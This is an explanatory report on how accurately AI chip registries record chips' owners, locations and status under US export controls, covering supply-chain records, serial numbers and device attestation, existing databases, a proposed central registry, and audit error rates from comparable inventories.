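# How accurate AI chip registries are, and how chip locations can be verified

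## What an AI chip registry records and who relies on it

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. Most are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), usually sold in servers that hold several. An AI chip registry is any record that lists individual chips or servers with their owner, location or status, whoever keeps it. A cloud company's asset database counts, and so would a government list of serial numbers and owners.

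Each entry in a chip registry starts as someone's statement about a chip. People can later move, sell, break or relabel the chip without updating the registry. The registry can then contain existence errors, which are entries for chips that aren't there, and completeness errors, which are chips that are there but have no entry.

### US export controls in brief

Much of the public interest in the location of AI chips comes from US export controls. Moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow is called diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022 and revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world with the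 AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Since January 2026 BIS has considered licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), though Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s there. A new BIS rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the new rule's main parts are a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties; a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities; and a worldwide licence requirement for chips going to data centres that rent large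 amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Congress may soon add the Chip Security Act, a location-verification bill. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* reported in early December that the bill had been cleared for the annual defence package.

### From the factory to the data centre

Before an Nvidia chip reaches a data centre in Southeast Asia, a foundry fabricates it to Nvidia's design, and a packaging and testing company finishes it. These firms already have reporting duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced extra checks for them, and foundries send BIS quarterly reports on certain chip designers they work for. These reports describe the foundries' customers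 but don't track individual chips.

Nvidia then sells it, and here the routes divide. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, map them: some end customers buy from Nvidia directly, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and some through distributors and resellers. If the chip goes to a server builder, Nvidia has a sales record that names the builder. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the company requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but sees very little of what happens further down, as Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports. (Nvidia now has tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, offered as part of the remedy.)

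The builder mounts the chip on a board and the board in a server. The server has its own serial number and product code, and from then on people buy, insure and ship the server rather than the chip. Unless the builder notes which chip went into which server and passes that information on, the chip's records end here, and later records cover only the server.

Export generates the most paperwork. The exporter holds a licence or the grounds for an exception, a purchase order, a commercial invoice and a statement of who will use the goods and for what. For goods leaving the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder also enters the shipment in the Automated Export System, which BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs can read but the public can't. The carrier adds an air waybill or a bill of lading, which describes the cargo and names the parties. BIS has the authority to compare all these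 documents, but according to Avellar and Grunewald, it is unclear how systematically it does so.

The server may next go to a distributor. The few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are many smaller firms scattered around the world. Each resale produces an invoice, but a private company keeps it in its own records and may be in another jurisdiction. The next buyer may also resell the server.

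This link is usually missing, and the law gives the big firms limited reason to look for it. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. But under BIS guidance, a firm must inquire when there are warning signs and may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but reading their records requires the cooperation of a foreign company or government. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that tracing the full path of every chip isn't feasible, and propose tracing a random sample instead. They expect document checks to work mainly on direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries, and warn that documents can be forged.

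Sales records can be accurate and still not show which country the chips are in. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter it, because sellers ship them straight to their final destination. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there.

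When a shipment arrives, a warehouse logs the delivery and the data centre adds the server to its inventory. That inventory is the first record in the chain meant to show what is on the site today. Export filings record each shipment but are not updated when a server fails, moves or is resold. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS did require them, with semi-annual reports, from one group of approved foreign facilities, the Data Center Validated End Users, but the November 2026 rule abolished that authorisation.

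The same rule created a monthly report for shipments to US-headquartered buyers in the five newly controlled countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report must contain: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the computing performance, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers, so BIS could learn that 400 servers of a given model went to Malaysia in March but be unable to tell, when inspecting a server, whether it was one of the 400.

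### What counts as one chip

Recent public figures on AI chips use at least four units. The 22 percent that Nvidia reported for Singapore is a share of revenue. US licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026 covered nearly 900,000 chips approved for Chinese companies. In an alleged smuggling case that GZERO Media (2026) describes, Taiwanese authorities counted 74 servers. The November rule sets its data-centre threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of rated computing speed. The German investors' article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) converts this to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 16,000 units a chip.

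Converting between counts of chips and counts of machines requires knowing the model and how many chips each machine holds, which varies. GZERO Media notes that a server can be the size of a refrigerator, weigh several thousand pounds and contain only a handful of chips. Under a rule that BIS kept in November, a foreign-made chip that falls under US controls stays under them even after it is built into a foreign-made board or server.

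The errors a registry can show depend on the unit it records, such as servers or chips. Suppose an operator has 1,000 servers with eight chips each, and someone has removed two chips from each of 100 servers. A registry of servers has no existence errors, because all 1,000 servers are still in their racks, but a registry of chips has 200 in 8,000 entries, or 2.5 percent.

Ordinary repairs cause a milder version of the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, in which about 0.45 percent were replaced each year because of hardware and memory failures. That rate would mean 36 replacements a year in the imaginary fleet. After each swap, the server's entry is still correct, but the chip's entry is wrong until a technician updates it.

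### Serial numbers, device keys and attestation

A registry nearly always identifies a chip by a serial number, which is printed on the board or server and typed or scanned into the record. Serial numbers are cheap, and anyone can check one by eye without switching the hardware on. But someone can peel the label off and stick it on other hardware, as US prosecutors say smugglers did using a hairdryer.

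A device key, by contrast, is a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer stores in the chip when making it, and that the chip uses to prove its identity. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) quotes James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, as saying that Nvidia's key sits on the die, the piece of silicon itself. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools rather than a hairdryer, though a well-funded thief might still manage it.

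The procedure that puts the key to use is attestation. In outline it works like this:

1. The party doing the checking, the verifier, sends the chip a fresh random number.
2. The chip combines that number with a description of its own configuration and signs the result with its device key. The key never leaves the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine chip.

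The random number stops a cheat from replaying an old reply. A valid signature means that a real chip with that key is switched on and has just answered, but it doesn't show where the chip is, which is a serious gap. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't answer at all, so attestation doesn't help during the part of the journey where the paper trail is weakest.

If a registry holds only serial numbers, an attestation reply can't confirm any entry until someone supplies a list that matches serial numbers to keys. The manufacturer is the most likely to have that list. Once the two are matched, they complement each other. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors use serial numbers for a quick screen, then confirm by attestation of a powered-on chip, which takes more time and resources.

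### Who relies on the count

Operators use a registry every day because they need to know what they have in order to repair it, rent it out and plan for more. The people who financed the hardware also rely on it. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by ABC News, and AI servers are a good part of what such companies are building. Lenders watch deliveries closely. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that if a borrower can't say when the chips will arrive, "the financing waits". A lender that has taken servers as security, or an auditor signing off a balance sheet, worries mostly about existence errors, where somebody has paid for or borrowed against recorded assets that aren't there.

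Export-control agencies share that worry for a different reason, since a chip missing from its authorised site may be in China. Inspectors also need the list before a visit, because they must know which chips belong in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS could then pick chips at random and require their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within a day or two.

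States might one day rely on a registry's count too, under an international agreement on AI. For them, the dangerous error would be an omitted chip rather than a false entry. A government that had promised to limit its computing power would have no motive to list chips it didn't own, but it might have a strong motive to leave some out. A registry with no false entries but a fifth of the chips missing would be close to worthless for such an agreement, even though it could completely satisfy a lender.

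### Owner, operator, contractor and user

Another difficulty is deciding whose chip it is, since up to four parties can have a claim to it. The owner bought it. The data-centre operator runs the building, including its power and cooling. A contractor, such as a system integrator preparing servers for delivery or a repair firm, may hold it temporarily. The remote user, who may be on another continent, runs programs on it over a network.

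Sometimes one company fills all these roles, as when a large cloud provider runs its own models on its own chips in its own building, but often they are split between companies. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, was still choosing tenants for a new Singapore site in November 2026, and the tenants would own the chips there. It said it might favour those who could more easily import GPUs under the new rules, according to The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Malaysia's government relied on the same division when it pledged to tell operators not to host blacklisted firms or lease them space, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports. BIS had divided the roles further in the Diffusion Rule, which allowed for different parties to own the data centre, guard it, own the computing equipment, secure the systems and have access to the computing,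 according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

A server's owner has an asset ledger, the operator has a plan of racks and tenants, the contractor has delivery notes or work orders, and the remote user has an account and a monthly bill. A registry with a single "company" column will mix these parties up. It may show a new owner when a server has only gone out for repair, or miss a sale when the server stayed in its rack.

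The remote user is the hardest of the four to identify. Remote access generally means using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, without receiving the hardware, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The data centre's customer can also be acting for another company, and the November rule extends to a data centre whose customer is outside the restricted countries but trains models for a company inside one.

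The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a chip that stays lawfully in an overseas data centre while a customer in a restricted country rents it remotely. Even a flawless registry would show only the correct owner, building and serial number, so it wouldn't reveal the rental. Better location technology wouldn't change this. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a location check would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". He meant this as reassurance about privacy, but it also describes a limit of location checks. To find out who uses a chip, and for what, an investigator needs the cloud provider's customer records. BIS now requires suppliers to obtain some of this information, namely details of a foreign data centre's checks on its own customers.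 If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight.

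## The registries that exist and what each covers

### Operators' own databases

Data-centre companies keep the most direct records of the chips, and a large operator usually has at least two. Its accountants keep a fixed-asset register, which records what the company paid and how the value has depreciated. One line in it may cover a whole batch of servers. Its engineers keep a separate inventory that lists each server's serial number, rack position and status. Some of these inventories also list individual chips, but many list only servers.

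Technicians update the engineers' inventory when they install, move, repair or remove a machine. Some operators use the inventory mainly for planning. The developers of NetBox, a popular open-source inventory tool, have long recommended using it to record how a network is meant to be, rather than how it currently is. A server can therefore have an entry and a rack position before anyone has unpacked it.

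Automatic discovery tools help operators check their inventories. Most servers contain a small management processor that stays on as long as the machine is plugged in. The discovery tool contacts this processor over the operator's internal network and requests a list of components, usually with models and serial numbers. On servers with Nvidia chips, a program can also get each chip's serial number from the driver, the software the operating system uses to control the chip. The tool then compares the results with the inventory and flags any mismatches.

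An operator that runs such a scan every night should notice most unrecorded swaps by morning. But the scan only reaches hardware that is plugged in and connected, so it can't distinguish a chip on a storeroom shelf from a stolen one. Companies that only rent out racks can't normally scan their tenants' networks. Unlike an attestation reply, an ordinary scan result isn't signed with a device key, so a dishonest operator could edit it before showing it to anyone.

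Each database covers one company, but a few of them would cover most of the world's AI hardware. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI. Most outsiders who check these companies' records are financial auditors, who test samples of assets because the balance sheet depends on them.

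### Makers' sales and warranty records

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, so its sales ledger covers more chips than any single operator's inventory. Nvidia adds an entry when it delivers to its immediate customer, who may be a server builder. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, getting a cluster of chips running can take weeks or months after delivery.

Nvidia seems to know something about its biggest final customers. It regularly tells investors that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data argues that this share must include purchases through intermediaries, because so much Nvidia hardware passes through them that direct sales alone couldn't plausibly reach half. But the share doesn't show where smaller buyers' chips went.

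Warranty records are more specific because they identify a board by serial number. The maker or server builder adds to them when an owner returns a failed board. Apart from tracking software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a warranty claim may be the only way a maker hears about a particular chip after selling it. At the 0.45 percent annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, fewer than one chip in 200 would appear in these records each year, and anyone holding a smuggled chip has a reason not to make a claim. Warranty records are therefore more useful for confirming that a chip has failed than for finding a missing one.

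### US export filings and licences

The closest thing the US government has to a registry is its export filings, which each cover a shipment, and its export licences, which each cover an authorised quantity.

Neither is a count of current stock, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Suppose exporters sent 1,500 chips to a Malaysian data centre over two years. In that time, 20 failed and the owner moved 300 to another site with permission. The filings would still add up to 1,500. An inspector who counted 1,180 chips couldn't tell from the filings whether smugglers had taken the other 320.

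Export filings also miss a lot of the trade. A server built in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia may need a US licence, because US export controls apply to its chips wherever they are. But the server never leaves a US port, so it normally produces no entry in the Automated Export System. The filings are confidential, so outsiders can't work out what share of exported chips they cover.

Licence records can overcount chips because they can include approved chips that were never delivered. The House committee's figure for Chinese companies, for example, counts approvals. Anyone using licence data as a registry needs to find out how many of the approved chips the seller delivered.

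### What Data Center Validated End Users had to report

The Data Center Validated End Users, the one group from which BIS required inventories, were companies that it vetted in advance so that suppliers could ship to their approved data centres without a separate licence each time. Under the rule that created the status, printed in the Federal Register (2024), each half-yearly report had to include, as appropriate:

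- the current inventory of controlled items received;
- the date each item arrived and who received it;
- a description of how the company was using its computing power;
- a list of current customers and what they used.

The customer list would have given BIS some view of the remote users whom an ordinary chip registry misses. The rule also allowed a company to transfer chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites. Foreign firms that re-exported chips to these data centres had to file their own reports twice a year, with quantities, values and destinations, so BIS could have compared the chips sent with the chips received. The rule did not list serial numbers as a required field.

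Reports for January to June were due on 15 July, and those for July to December on 15 January. A chip that disappeared on 1 July might therefore not show up as missing for six and a half months. To be approved, companies had to agree to let US officials visit and check the records. The scheme was also small, as BIS expected the rule to produce about ten applications.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tightened these requirements. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the guidelines, calls for "a complete facility-specific chip accounting" each February and August, including the company's parents and subsidiaries. The accounting had to explain chips lost to damage, failure, relocation and resale. Companies had 30 days to report a theft or loss in transit, and had to dispose of old chips by verifiable methods. On paper, this came close to tracking chips from delivery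 to scrapping, although by quantity and type rather than individually. An accredited outside assessor had to certify the data centres' security every year, but the guidelines did not require such certification for the chip counts.

Read literally, the paragraph on installed chips covered only data centres in the small group of close US allies and left out the countries where BIS would presumably have most wanted the numbers. This may have been a drafting error. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) explains that the rule deferred enforcement for 120 days. The Trump administration never enforced it, so companies probably never filed the stricter reports anyway. BIS has since abolished the authorisation, and its new monthly reports cover only shipments.

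### Epoch AI's data centres

People without access to company or government files have to rely on public estimates, and Epoch AI publishes some of the most detailed. The original 13 US sites in its data-centre database had about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By mid-September 2026, the database covered an estimated 44 percent across 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. The database's *Methodology* gives a figure of 46 percent for 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because both the computing power at the sites and the world total are estimates.

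The entries are buildings and campuses. Nobody at Epoch AI counts chips in a rack, and for most sites its researchers work towards a chip count from outside:

1. They find a site through news, company statements, permits or satellite images.
2. They count the cooling units and fans visible outside and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove.
3. From this they calculate the site's IT power, meaning the electricity available to its computing equipment.
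4. They infer the chip model from the owner and the opening date, unless someone has disclosed it.
5. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment.

If a building has 100 megawatts of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each, the overhead factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI uses for servers not made by Nvidia brings the power per chip to 1,740 watts, so the building holds about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which gives a range of 41,000 to 80,000 chips. That range doesn't account for the possibility of guessing the wrong chip model.

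Tests of the cooling method gave better results. In two cases where the researchers obtained a site's true cooling capacity, the model's estimate was almost exactly right, and in others it was 77 to 118 percent of a reference value. But these results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the reference data after larger errors at first. They can also misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building of that size, but they could easily miss a smaller one.

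Epoch AI may update its database when a new satellite image, permit or announcement appears. The database is weakest on sites below 100 megawatts, which may never make the news, and on standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. It mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI compares several sources for a site where it can, and publishes some of its calculations so that others can repeat them. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite imagery as an independent check on permits and company statements. Its author worked on Epoch AI's project, so the study doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's work.

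### Epoch AI's chip owners and GPU clusters

Epoch AI's ownership data uses sales to estimate totals for most major chip designers. The totals are in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak computing speed. They are not chip counts, since a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides Nvidia's sales among buyers by combining Nvidia's own remarks, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending, then adjusting the shares until they are consistent. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025 from about 11 to about 13 percent because Meta's spending had grown too fast for the lower figure. This method is sensible but relies on judgment. Some of the resulting intervals are fairly narrow. The estimate for Google's own chips is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with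 an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. The report ranks its Nvidia estimates as the most reliable and those for Amazon's Trainium chips as the least reliable.

The ownership data's weakness for export control is its "Other" category, which holds a significant minority of the world's computing power. The category includes most neoclouds, which are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, along with smaller businesses and research bodies. The data describes big companies better than the small buyers at the end of a chain of resellers. It also doesn't show which country a chip is in. Its default figures for China leave out smuggled chips, although users can switch on a separate estimate. It defines ownership informally and counts rented computing power as the cloud company's, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear as owners.

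A third Epoch AI dataset lists GPU clusters, large groups of AI chips on one campus. Researchers find these clusters through news articles, press releases and reports on how companies trained their models. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* estimates that the list covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese systems and rounds their specifications so that outsiders can't match those entries to a building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper on this dataset, notes that many of the systems are open to remote customers.

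### The EU database and national inventories

The European Union has a compulsory database of data centres, but it's about energy. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report each year on matters such as electricity, water, waste heat and floor space. They don't have to report how many AI chips they have, so even a complete database would give an export-control inspector only a list of buildings to ask about. The operators supply the figures themselves, and the public sees only totals by country. Many of the data centres that should have reported in the first round, in 2024, did not.

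China's industry ministry publishes national totals of computing power in operations per second, which don't show which chips are in which building. There is no public sign that China keeps a list of individual chips, though the government could have a private one.

No government is publicly known to run a registry of individual AI chips across companies. In the United States, Avellar and Grunewald were still proposing one in September 2026. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have come close by letting the Commerce Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user.

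### Proposals for a central registry

The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to check compliance with rules on large AI training runs. His scheme includes monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody can escape the checks by collecting untracked chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, recommended a registry for export control the same year. Grunewald is also an author of the 2026 proposal, which develops the earlier paper and shouldn't count as separate support.

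The registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose would list only serial numbers and owners. But BIS would also need locations, because it couldn't run their proposed random returns without knowing which country a chip should be in. Elsewhere they suggest registering chips at specific places to make location checks harder to fool. It would also help to record the device key, the chip's status and the date somebody last confirmed the entry.

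Resale is harder to design for. If only sellers report, a smuggler can register a chip to a company without that company's knowledge. If the buyer must also confirm the sale, the seller can remain responsible for the chip until the buyer does. Someone who secretly resold a chip would then still be its registered owner and would have to explain why it was missing when BIS asked to see it.

Such an owner might falsely claim that the chip had died. A registry could require proof of scrapping, such as the maker's record of a returned board, and BIS could watch for owners who report suspiciously many failures. At a rate of 0.45 percent a year, a company with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 annually. If it wrote off 400, BIS would have reason to visit, though the company might just be retiring old hardware or running it harder than the research centre that produced the 0.45 percent figure.

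The main argument for a registry is that BIS could compare records that are now kept in separate places. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to reveal contradictory reports and patterns of diversion. A registry would also make the random returns possible.

Cost is one objection, since BIS has outdated technology and a fairly small budget. Avellar and Grunewald don't think the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully close the gap. The list itself might be cheap, but random returns would cost more because embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a fake or a swapped serial number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A registry that covered only new chips would also start out missing the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that companies had received by late 2025.

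Companies may object that a central registry would show rivals or thieves who has how much computing power and where. The risk is real, but BIS already holds confidential export filings and was prepared to collect customer lists from Validated End Users. It would have to protect the registry at least as well as it protects those filings.

Foreign resellers are a more serious problem, since Avellar and Grunewald accept that BIS may not get the cooperation it needs in every country. The registry would probably be most accurate for large cloud companies and least accurate for resellers. It could still be useful for tracing resold chips if it identified the last owner who had confirmed having the chip, because an investigator would know where to start.

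### The registries compared

| Registry | Unit | Who enters the data | What triggers an update | Coverage | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's asset database | Server, sometimes chip | Operator's staff and discovery tools | Delivery, repair, move, removal or scan | One company's hardware | Financial auditors test samples |
| Maker's sales records | Sale | Chipmaker | Delivery to the immediate customer | The maker's whole output | Auditors check revenue, not location |
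| Warranty records | Board | Maker or server builder | Claim for a failed board | Failed boards that owners return | None routinely |
| US export filings | Shipment | Exporter or freight forwarder | Export from the United States | Not public; misses most trade between foreign countries | BIS can compare documents; unclear how often it does |
| US export licences | Authorised quantity | Exporter applies, BIS decides | Application or decision | Licensed exports, including chips never shipped | BIS review |
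| Data Center Validated End User reports (abolished November 2026) | Controlled items in stock | Approved company | Every six months | BIS expected about ten applications | US officials could visit |
| Epoch AI, data centres | Building or campus | Researchers | New image, permit or disclosure | 46% of AI computing power (interval 30–79%) | Some calculations public |
| Epoch AI, chip owners | H100-equivalent | Researchers | New sales and spending data | Most major designers' estimated sales; a significant minority under "Other" | Calculations public |
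| Epoch AI, GPU clusters | Cluster on one campus | Researchers | New public report | 10–20% of cluster performance, March 2025 | Public sources, except for Chinese systems |
| EU data-centre database | Data centre | Operator | Once a year | Sites of 500 kW or more; many did not report in 2024 | Limited; site data not public |
| Central registry (proposed) | Chip | Exporters, owners and, where possible, foreign resellers | Sale, move or scrapping | None yet | Random returns and inspections |

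## Measuring a registry's accuracy, and the error rates found in comparable ones

A chip registry can be accurate in some respects but not others, so a single accuracy figure means little unless the auditor explains which errors were counted and what the denominator is. Six measures cover most of what a registry's users need to know.

### The six measures

An auditor tests existence by picking entries from the registry and looking for the chips. The error rate is the share of the entries she checked that have no chip. She tests completeness by picking chips in the building and looking for their entries. That error rate is the share of the chips she checked that are unlisted. Ticking chips off a printout of the registry measures only existence, because she won't look for chips that aren't on the printout.

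The other four measures apply to chips that are both in the registry and in the building:

- Identity: the share of chips whose device key doesn't belong to the recorded serial number, out of the chips she tested by attestation.
- Location: the share of chips that are somewhere other than the recorded place, out of the listed chips she found.
- Status: the share with the wrong recorded condition, such as "in service" for a dead chip in a drawer, out of the listed chips she found.
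- Custody: the share recorded under the wrong owner, operator or contractor, again out of the listed chips she found.

Whether a misplaced chip counts as an existence error or a location error depends on how much the audit covers. If a chip registered in one building is in another of the company's buildings, an auditor who checks only the first building will record it as missing, while one who checks the whole company will record it as in the wrong place.

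### A worked example

Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips at one site, and auditors check every entry and search the whole building. They can't find 200 of the listed chips, and they find 200 chips that have no entry. The building holds 9,800 listed chips and 200 unlisted ones, so the registry's total of 10,000 is correct even though the registry is wrong about 400 chips.

Suppose also that 9,000 of the listed chips they found were running and answered an attestation request, and that the auditors noted every other mistake they came across. Their results might look like this:

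| Measure | Errors | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 200 listed chips absent | 10,000 entries | 2.0% |
| Completeness | 200 chips with no entry | 10,000 chips in the building | 2.0% |
| Identity | 9 chips whose key and serial number don't match | 9,000 listed chips that answered | 0.1% |
| Location | 294 chips in the wrong rack | 9,800 listed chips found | 3.0% |
| Status | 147 chips marked "in service" but dead or in storage | 9,800 listed chips found | 1.5% |
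| Custody | 98 chips under the wrong holder | 9,800 listed chips found | 1.0% |

The company could defend several different error rates for this registry. Comparing totals gives an error rate of zero. Dividing the 400 absent or unlisted chips by the 10,200 chips involved gives 3.9 percent. A stricter standard, which *An Analysis of the Effect of Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2016) mentions before using a simpler one, counts a record as inaccurate if any of its fields is wrong. If no chip has more than one fault, 748 of the 10,000 entries are wrong by that standard, or 7.5 percent. If some chips have several faults, the rate could be as low as 4.9 percent.

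The 200 absent and 200 unlisted chips could also be the result of 200 unrecorded replacements. When a technician replaces a failed chip and doesn't update the registry, the old serial number becomes an existence error and the new one a completeness error. But at the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, 200 replacements would take more than four years, and none of them could have been recorded in that time, so an auditor given this explanation should ask for the repair invoices.

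### The same errors, weighed twice

Suppose the auditors trace the 200 absent chips and find that the company moved 180 to its other building across town, scrapped 15, and sold five to a buyer who took them abroad without a licence.

The operator's engineers will care most about the 180 chips, because somebody will waste hours looking for them. Its accountants will want to write off the 15. The five it sold may bother the company least, since it was paid for them. An export-control agency would rank the three groups in the opposite order. It would worry most about the five, because they were diverted. The 15 are harmless if the agency is satisfied that the company really scrapped them, and the 180 are still in the right country, though a licence may tie them to one building. The existence error rate is 2 percent for both the company and the agency, and the agency can't tell from that figure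 whether it has a case.

An operator and the agency also view unlisted chips differently. The operator may feel that 200 unlisted chips make up for 200 missing ones, because it can still run 10,000 chips' worth of work. The agency can't offset one against the other, because it has to ask where the missing chips went, and how and under which licence the unlisted ones arrived.

None of the sources cited here gives an error rate for an AI chip registry, or for data-centre hardware records in general. The nearest evidence comes from audits of other items that organisations are supposed to track, such as test equipment, missiles and laptops.

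### Counting items without identifying them

The most useful of these audits for an AI chip registry is *DOD Financial Management* (2026), by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO examined Air Force equipment held by contractors and tested existence and completeness separately at each site it sampled.

The Air Force's stock system listed 140 items at a contractor's facility on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Auditors looked for a random sample of 58 and couldn't find 14, or 24 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 34 percent). At a second contractor's plant in San Antonio, where the list had 1,085 items, they found errors in 31 of 68 sampled records, or 46 percent (interval 32 to 57 percent).

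The 46 percent error rate is less serious than it sounds, because only 11 of the 31 errors were missing items, or 16 percent of the sample. In 17 cases the quantity was wrong, and in three the Air Force had put the item in the wrong category. The auditors also checked in the other direction, from objects at the sites to the records. They couldn't match 27 of the 36 objects they picked at the San Antonio plant to an entry in the Air Force's system, compared with 4 of 38 at Eglin. They didn't choose these objects at random, so these results can't be projected onto everything at the two sites.

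GAO mixes two measures in its own summary. It reports that the auditors "could not locate" 18 of 96 items at Eglin, but only 14 were missing. The auditors had seen the other four on the site and found no proper record of them. The total of 96 also combines two samples, one of 58 records and one of 38 objects. The resulting 19 percent is therefore neither the share of records whose items were missing nor the share of objects without a proper record.

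The underlying problem at both sites was that the stock system recorded a stock number and quantity for each type of item, but no serial numbers. If a contractor returned one of several identical oscilloscopes, the Air Force couldn't tell which one. At Eglin, the contractor had already returned all 14 missing items.

The Air Force did much better with vehicles, which it tracks in a system that has serial-number fields. The auditors found all 61 vehicles and other items they sampled from that system at Eglin, and all 73 at Sheppard Air Force Base in Texas. Even if 4 percent of the records were wrong, a sample of 73 would show no errors about one time in 20. In the completeness test at Sheppard, the auditors couldn't trace 2 of 17 items, one of which had an inaccurate label. GAO also reports no errors among 187 aircraft pods at a missile plant in Arizona, although it confirmed 78 of them from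 earlier Air Force inventory checks or shipping documents. Serial numbers probably aren't the only reason for the better results, since trucks are also harder to lose than signal generators.

Shops also count items by type, and their records are worse still. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) found that 65 percent of nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer were inaccurate. Each record gives the quantity of one product, such as 14 bottles of a shampoo, and is counted as wrong if it is off by even one bottle. Kang and Gershwin (2004) found larger errors at another retailer, where about one record in four was off by six or more items.

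Some of these errors exist before a shop has sold anything. Supply Chain Management Review's *Inventory accuracy essential but often overlooked* describes an electronics retailer where 25 percent of the records for a new store were wrong before it opened, probably because of mistakes at the distribution centre. A data centre that copies its supplier's packing list into its registry could also copy the supplier's mistakes.

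### Weapons that change hands

The United States tracks some of the weapons it sends abroad by serial number in a central database, which resembles the proposed chip registry more closely than the other registries discussed here. Officials must count each weapon within 90 days of its entry in the database and then once a year. If they miss a deadline, the database marks the weapon as delinquent, even if it isn't missing.

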